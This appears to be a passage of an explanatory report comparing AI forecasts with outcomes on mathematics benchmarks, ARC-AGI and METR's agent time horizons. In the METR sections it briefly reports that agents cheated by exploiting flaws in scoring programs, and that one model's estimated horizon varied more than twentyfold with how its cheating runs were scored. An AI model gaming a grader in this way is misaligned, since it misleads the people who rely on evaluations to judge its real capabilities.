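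Forecasts about models that anyone could use were also fairly cautious. Between March and early July 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when a publicly available language model would win gold moved from November 2025 to January 2026. Tomorrow's World Today reported that no public model scored above 13 points when researchers tested them on the 2025 problems. But Moshkov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and Yang, which reached gold level by having publicly available models repeatedly check and revise their own proofs. Public models were therefore either months or a full year behind the companies' private ones, depending on how much help the rules allow.

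## Did research-level mathematics also arrive ahead of forecast?

A gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, but a research problem can occupy a specialist for days or years. Many forecasters doubted that AI's success at the Olympiad would carry over to research problems.

The best-known test of advanced mathematics is FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the original version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 much harder ones in Tier 4, which Epoch added in July 2025. The lower tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. AI systems submit a short program that returns the answer, often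 a whole number, and a computer checks it. They do not have to write proofs.

The mathematician Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, expected at the launch that AI would be unable to solve the problems for at least several years.

### Scores and forecasts to the end of 2025

| Date | System | Problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best available | Original set | 2% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | Original set, tested by OpenAI | About 25% |
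| End of 2025 | Best available | Tiers 1 to 3 | 40.7% |
| July 2025 | Best available | Tier 4 | About 5% |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Tier 4 | 19% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, corrected | 97.6% |

The o3 result is not directly comparable with Epoch's own figures. OpenAI ran the test itself on a smaller set of 180 problems, and it may have used more computing power. In November 2025, Epoch also began letting systems use ten times as much text on each problem.

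Near-term forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark were accurate. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Epoch AI gives the median forecast in the AI Digest survey as 40%, and a group of 22 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* predicted 42.4%.

Some people had thought much faster progress was possible. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026* drew 293 forecasters and resolved to no, because the best score was less than half the threshold. The results of September 2026 suggest that anyone who had thought "yes" more likely was less than a year too early.

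### Saturation in 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4 in September 2026, solving 40 of its 41 private problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best systems.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original tier, along with their solutions. This access cannot explain much of Astra's score, because Astra missed only one problem and so must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch had kept from OpenAI.

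Longer-range forecasts were too slow. In mid-December 2024, days before OpenAI announced o3, the Manifold market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied a 20% chance of that score by the end of 2026, with a median in 2028. By July 2025, the implied chance had risen to 57%. Only 41 people had traded in the market by then, but the large shift after o3 resembles how Steinhardt's forecasters reacted to the 2022 results.

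Experts expected even slower progress. In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts in its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to forecast the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 23% had a median forecast of at least 90% on Tiers 1 to 3, the level it defines as saturation. A quarter forecast 60% or less, so the median expert's forecast was between 60% and 90%. The best score at the time was 19%.

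LEAP's question covers the easier tiers, while Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4. But a system that solves 40 of 41 research-level problems should also score above 90% on the easier ones. If so, AI reached a level in 2026 that more than three-quarters of the experts did not expect by the end of 2030.

### What the corrections change

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Few people had expected so many errors. In October 2025, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be safe.

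If an answer key is wrong, the grader marks a correct answer as a mistake. A third of the problems in the original set had fatal errors, so a perfect solver would have scored about 67%, and the 85% in the Metaculus question was probably out of reach for any AI. One user had listed the error rate as a reason for doubt, but guessed it was 10%.

The errors also make the near-term forecasts look better than they were. If the best system of December 2025 earned no points on the flawed third of the problems, its score of 40.7% means it solved about 60% of the sound ones. Forecasters who predicted 40% may therefore have been right about the score but underestimated the system's ability. The underestimate is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because a system can sometimes earn the point on a flawed problem.

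Corrections to the problems explain little of the rise in Tier 4 scores. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems, but excluding all 19 would raise the July 2025 score from about 5% to at most 8%.

### Answers and proofs

FrontierMath scores may overstate how well AI does research, because a system can find the right number through a guess or a pattern it cannot justify, while mathematicians must prove their results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested proofs directly. Several AI systems were given ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research, and referees judged the solutions.

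Scientific American called the results mixed. For six or seven of the ten problems, at least one AI gave an essentially correct answer, but the systems also produced a lot of faulty work that people had to sift through. In 2026 AI systems could often find proofs but could not reliably tell good ones from bad.

Epoch AI also collects problems that nobody has solved. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first AI solution to one of them, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and had since tried several times to prove. Brian judged the solution publishable in a standard specialist journal. On 1 May 2026, Epoch's index still listed no more than one solved problem. Forecasters on Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems* had considered this the most likely result and put the chance of two or more at roughly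 37%.

Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes a harder set that Epoch added in September. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose its 68 problems, which were posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and were still open in August 2026. An AI must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, so the test can require proofs and still need no human referee.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

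In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous open problems in mathematics and offered a $1 million prize for each. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when LEAP surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports how likely they thought AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" another.

| By | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
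|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers, so expertise made little difference. Those who gave low forecasts argued that the problems need new concepts, while AI applies known techniques. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

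People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. That problem, the Navier–Stokes question, asks whether, under the equations that describe fluid flow, a smoothly moving fluid always stays smooth or its speed can become infinite in a finite time.

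On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a breakdown can happen. Hassabis's date was about two months too early, though he was referring to his own company's work.

OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved and set an unreleased model to work on all six open ones on 1 September, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The effort grew to as many as 10,000 AI agents and took about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher.

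Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on work that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had kept in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied it. The dispute matters more for credit than for the forecast, because he and Alpöge had also used AI and LEAP's question also counts substantial help from AI.

### How well do the proofs stand up?

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's result. On 11 September the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised a "deliberately unhurried" review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The proof applies an outside force to the fluid, which the institute's rules allow. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a breakdown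 without one, but they had not yet released a data file that others need to check their claim.

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement typed into it. People still have to check that this statement is the real problem and that any written version gives the same argument. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code do not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code still solves the problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

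Two more claims followed. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. This is the strongest outside check any of the AI claims has had. Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand the parts Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

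The other claim covers half of a Millennium problem about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In November, five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted its proof that the theory is mathematically sound. They have published the Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to fully understand. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he thinks ten people like Tadeusz Balaban, whose methods the proof extends, could have finished it by the 1990s. He guesses that the other half, the mass gap, is still "pretty far off".

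OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts on 6 October. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven per group of results. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but mathematicians have not yet assessed most of the collection. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one agent and one prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who would treat that claim as unverified until others can run the model.

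Whether LEAP's forecasters were wrong depends partly on what the question counts as a solution. The Clay institute considers a proof only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Many forecasters with low estimates thought this rule made a qualifying solution by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible whatever AI achieved, so the 10% partly reflected the institute's procedure. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to make an award for Alpöge's proof. Commenting on that proof, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules were "drawn up in a pre-AI era".

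If the mathematics is what counts, the experts gave a 10% chance to something that happened within about a year. One miss is weak evidence of bias, and the later proofs add little because they are not independent. Christiano missed by about as much when he gave an 8% chance to an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal.

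## How fast did ARC-AGI scores rise, and what had been expected?

François Chollet, an AI researcher, built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) to test how AI systems cope without the huge written record of earlier solutions that they can draw on in mathematics. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule may be to complete a pattern, to make shapes fall as if under gravity, or to remove everything except the largest shape. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid.

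In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. A program can become superhuman at one game, such as Go, by storing and retrieving patterns from enormous amounts of practice. Each ARC task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and gives only a few examples, too few for statistical learning. The tasks assume only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. According to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Chollet designed 1,000 tasks by hand, published 400 and kept 600 hidden.

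### Three versions of the test

Scores on version 1 stayed low for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. In June 2024 the best AI score was still 34%, compared with 85% for people, according to *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that training language models on more text improved their recall of familiar patterns but did not prepare them for new ones. Scores rose once models could reason at length before answering.

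OpenAI's o3, which uses extended reasoning, scored 87.5% on version 1 of ARC-AGI in December 2024. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet calling this "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". Models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, which supports his doubts about plain language models.

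Version 2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning for each task, so people needed about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. The average person solved 60% of the tasks, and o3 solved about 3%.

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the controls and the goal without instructions, by experimenting. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person could finish them all.

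Version 3 is also scored differently. For each level the AI completes, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the AI used, and squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% credit. Later levels count for more, and a run stops once the AI has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An AI that finished every level just inside that limit would score only 4%, so an AI can complete many levels and still score near zero.

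| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2024 | Best available | 34% | |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 87.5% | Above the contest's limit |
| 2 | Spring 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | About 3% | |
| 2 | End of 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | $0.20 a task |
| 2 | End of 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a task |
| 2 | End of 2025 | Poetiq, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 a task |
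| 2 | February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | |
| 3 | March 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 3 | July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 3 | July 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 3 | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |

Most of these scores come from a "semi-private" set of tasks. The foundation does not publish these tasks, but it has to send them to companies' servers to test the companies' models, which carries a small risk of leaks. The contest winner's 24% comes from a fully private set. AI first scored above 85% on version 1 about five years after its release, and reached almost the same score on version 2 within eleven months of its release.

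### What forecasters expected

The clearest advance forecasts were for version 1. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* had a median date of July 2026. It resolved on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3's result, about a year and a half earlier than forecast. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*, had a median of February 2026, more than a year too late.

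These errors are weak evidence, because only four people answered the first question and six answered the second. The six gave an 8% chance to a date before October 2024 and a 25% chance to one before about June 2025. The actual date fell between those two, which was earlier than they expected but well within an ordinary range of uncertainty.

A larger group bet on a stricter question. The foundation's grand prize required a score of 85% on the private tasks, low computing costs and published code. On 16 December 2024, traders on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* put the chance at 49%. Four days later o3 passed 85%, sooner than the Metaculus forecasters expected, but it cost far too much to run to qualify. Nobody won the prize in 2024 or 2025.

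In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* gave an 8% chance that an open system would reach 85% on version 2 within the contest's spending limit of about $0.42 a task. The best entry scored 24%, within the 20% to 30% range to which Good Judgment Open forecasters had given a 54% chance.

Forecasters did worse on a question without the cost limit. In October 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 6% chance that the top score on version 2 would reach 50% that year. By the end of the year, ARC Prize had verified a score of 54% for Poetiq, whose system uses another company's model to revise an answer repeatedly. If the market counted such systems, the score passed 50% within about two months of the 6% forecast. This miss is more striking than the Metaculus errors because it happened over so short a time, but it is only one question.

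Traders' odds that someone would win the version 2 prize by the end of 2026 also rose. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* gave a 21% chance, and the average expected date was November 2031. By June 2026, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* stood at 45%. Google's 84.6% score came out between those dates, though it did not meet the prize's conditions.

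The best-documented expectation for ARC-AGI-3 came from its developer, the ARC Prize Foundation. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation recalls its hypothesis that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. In the test where Astra scored highest, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, so the foundation was wrong about the kind of gap that would remain. But it had given no date or probability, so nobody can say how many months early Astra was or how surprised the foundation should have been. Of the three versions of ARC-AGI, version 3 had the steepest rise in scores but the least support for the label "faster than forecast".

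The low early scores may also have misled people. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that he had not fully appreciated that gains from a low score should be judged by ratio rather than by percentage points. On version 3, the best score rose from 0.5% to 30.2% in about four months, a sixtyfold increase. The scoring exaggerates such jumps because it squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions. An AI that goes from using four times as many actions as a human to twice as many raises its credit from about 6% to 25%.

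### Is Astra's score 62.7% or 99.9%?

The foundation published two scores for Astra on the same day: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between turns, and older parts of a long conversation are compressed instead of dropped. The Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000.

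OpenAI had already found in July that the same two features tripled the score of GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. Much of what held Astra back in the Standard harness was therefore limited memory rather than limited reasoning.

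TNW also objects to the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Critics cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* add that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter. These are good reasons to rank companies by the Standard score, but they matter less for judging how far AI has come, since remembering earlier reasoning is a general ability and gives the model no hints about the games. At launch, the foundation expected companies to build the best ideas from outside harnesses into their own products.

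A harness written for particular games may not help on others. When the foundation tested one with Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. For this reason the foundation does not count results on the 25 public games, which developers can study in advance. One of its own demonstration harnesses scored 95.3% on them by drawing on human solutions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Agno, a company that sells agent software, reports a perfect score in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, but this is weak evidence of how its system would do on new games. Strands Agents, another software maker, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its harness, but the foundation has not verified that result.

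### Training, spending and tests built to be hard

The foundation thinks that AI companies' models have seen many ARC-like tasks in training, whether or not the companies intended it. While solving version 2 tasks, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's usual number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A company could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers and train on the correct ones. The hidden tasks would then no longer be new to the model in the way Chollet intended.

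*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model that the IT company Cognizant trained from scratch on ARC data alone, in about four hours on a single chip. The model solved about 76% of version 1's public evaluation tasks, but the same approach solved only about 17% of version 2. A high score on version 1 therefore doesn't require general ability, which weakens the claim that o3's result showed a leap in intelligence. But the Metaculus questions were only about when a system would reach 85%, so the forecasts were too slow however the score was achieved.

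High spending affects the forecasts more directly, because only some of the questions set a cost limit. People who expected cheap systems to lag were right through the end of 2025, when Poetiq's system scored a little over twice as high as the contest winner but cost 150 times as much per task. On version 3, Astra's Standard run cost about $475 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

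A further objection is that the foundation designs each version to be hard for the AI of its day. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) explains that each new version addresses weaknesses exposed by progress on the previous one. The first scores are therefore almost guaranteed to be low, and they can rise quickly once companies work on the weakness the new version targets. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months does not mean AI as a whole improved more than a hundredfold.

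Forecasters could have expected a fast rise. Assuming in March 2026 that scores on version 3 would rise as quickly as they had on version 2, a forecaster would have predicted about 85% by February 2027. Five months before that date, Astra had reached 62.7% with the Standard harness, so the prediction may turn out about right. For scores with the Provider Adapter, the prediction was at least five months too late.

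## Did the length of tasks that AI agents can do outrun forecasts?

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress by the time a skilled person needs for the tasks AI can do. This unit stays the same from year to year, whereas the best ARC-AGI scores fell almost to zero with each new version and so do not form one continuous trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, called the time horizon. An AI agent is a model that works through a task step by step with software tools. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

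The length of tasks that AI agents can do has grown steadily enough to extrapolate with simple arithmetic. But the best-documented forecasts for 2026 look too low, mainly because forecasters gave more weight to the slower trend since 2019 than to the faster one since 2024.

### From timed people to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. The tasks are self-contained, cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be marked by a computer. METR hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses other evidence, such as experts' estimates.

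The agent then attempts every task six times. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find runs in which the agent cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and rescores those runs where necessary.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, with success on one axis and task length on the other. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

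where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is five hours and k is 1. The agent's predicted success rate is then 67% on tasks of two and a half hours, 50% on tasks of five hours and 33% on tasks of ten. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%, which here is an hour and a quarter. The flatter the curve, the further apart the two horizons lie.

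A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

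### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. The table gives those estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5, followed by two later models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
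| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, which lowered the January values for recent models by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 figure dates from after the correction.

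In its 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January data gave about the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A blog post on the January figures, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Its author thought AI companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and could not keep doing so for much more than a year.

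That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week. Faisal's figures are second-hand, from a report by the news site The Information.

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old task set and 61-fold on the new one, so the doubling time was about six months on the old set and five on the new. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A forecaster who took the 89-day doubling time as a fact about AI alone would therefore have been overconfident, though both task sets show faster growth since 2024 than before.

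### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra published her forecast on Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026, two weeks before the new estimates. METR's longest published horizon at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old task set. Her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure well, which she guessed would actually be about 40 hours.

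From the release of Opus 4.5 to December 2026 is about 13 months, so each figure implies a doubling time.

| Forecast or trend | Horizon in December 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8 months |
| Trend since 2019 | About 17 hours | 7 months |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours | 5.6 months |
| Cotra's 80th percentile | About 40 hours | 4.3 months |
| Faster trend | About 46 hours | 4 months |
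| METR's January estimate of the trend since 2024 | Just over 100 hours | 89 days |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra explains that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours and that she raised her median because the recent pace might be faster. But her median was still closer to the long-run trend, and even a steady four-month doubling would have taken the horizon past her 80th percentile.

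Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. On the path to Cotra's median, a model released that month would have had a horizon of six to seven hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote on 5 March that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

She considered the 12-hour estimate too noisy to take literally, so she based her case on results from the longest tasks. METR's set had 19 software-engineering tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. It seemed implausible to her that after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Her new guess for the end of the year was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

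The revised forecast may be too high. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about one working week, or 40 hours, it is close to Cotra's original 80th percentile and well short of 100 hours. Newer models could still lengthen the horizon before the year ends, and METR's latest tasks differ from the ones she had in mind. So far, the outcome is near the upper end of the range Cotra gave in January. Her original forecast was slightly low, but it did not fail as the 2021 MATH forecasts did.

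Cotra's post also questions whether the measure still makes sense for very long tasks. Splitting a one-hour test fix among several people would not help, but a month of software work usually divides into parts that a team can do at the same time. If an agent can do 80-hour tasks reliably, other agents might break a year-long project into such pieces and hand them out. Horizons could then lengthen much faster than any past trend implies. She doubts that this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. METR counts only coherent units of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems remain one-hour tasks.

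### The expert panel's forecasts

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group about the 80% horizon in LEAP, its recurring survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

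METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of December, more than seven months away, and was only 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. People who answered in the last three days could have known this result, so the earlier forecasts may have been lower.

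The forecasts match the old trend closely. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours on 20 April and doubles every seven months, it reaches 3.4 to 3.5 hours at the end of December. Doubling every four months would give more than six hours. The panel may have had reason to prefer the slower rate, because readers of *METR Time Horizons* had pointed out that the 80% series rose quickly up to o3 and then returned to roughly its earlier slope. But a single release soon produced almost all the growth the panel expected for the rest of the year.

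LEAP also had a longer-range question about when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the answers were more cautious. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. If Mythos Preview's 3 hours and 6 minutes doubled every seven months, the pre-2024 rate, it would reach eight hours early in 2027. The median expert therefore expected progress to slow to well below that rate.

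Cotra's miss and the panel's are not independent, because both forecasts were about the same chart and new Anthropic models made both look low within three months of each other.

### How far to trust the estimates

To find where the best agents' success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that those agents fail. Such tasks were scarce by early 2026. Time Horizon 1.1 had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of these. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this expanded set as "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

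The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, shows how imprecisely the test measured the strongest models. At 5 hours, the model would have been no better than Opus 4.5, and at 66 hours it would have passed Cotra's whole range for December. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the acceleration of those months might be a statistical artefact. This caution is fair for one model, but later results make it less likely that the whole rise was noise.

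The treatment of cheating can affect an estimate even more than the number of tasks. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider either figure robust. Counting cheating as success makes an agent look far more capable than it is, while counting it as failure may exclude tasks that the agent could have solved honestly. The lower figure would fall short of Cotra's 20th-percentile forecast, and the higher one would be more than ten times her median forecast. Forecasting questions about time horizons therefore need to specify how cheating will be scored.

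Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that the sample of people it timed is very small and biased towards METR's peers. METR itself lists several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a computer marks them, they involve no other people or agents, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. It also thinks its human times are probably too long, because a contractor new to a project works more slowly than someone who knows it.

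These objections affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time the same. The forecasts would be just as wrong, since Cotra and the LEAP panel were predicting METR's own figure. The objections are much stronger against the claim that an AI with a 12-hour horizon can replace a person for 12 hours.

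In November, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, exponential growth continued on some capabilities, but the models did worse on work that needs judgment than on coding. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the weak results.

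One likely cause is that companies train these models with reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is hard to apply to choices such as which line of research to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### Horizons on real work

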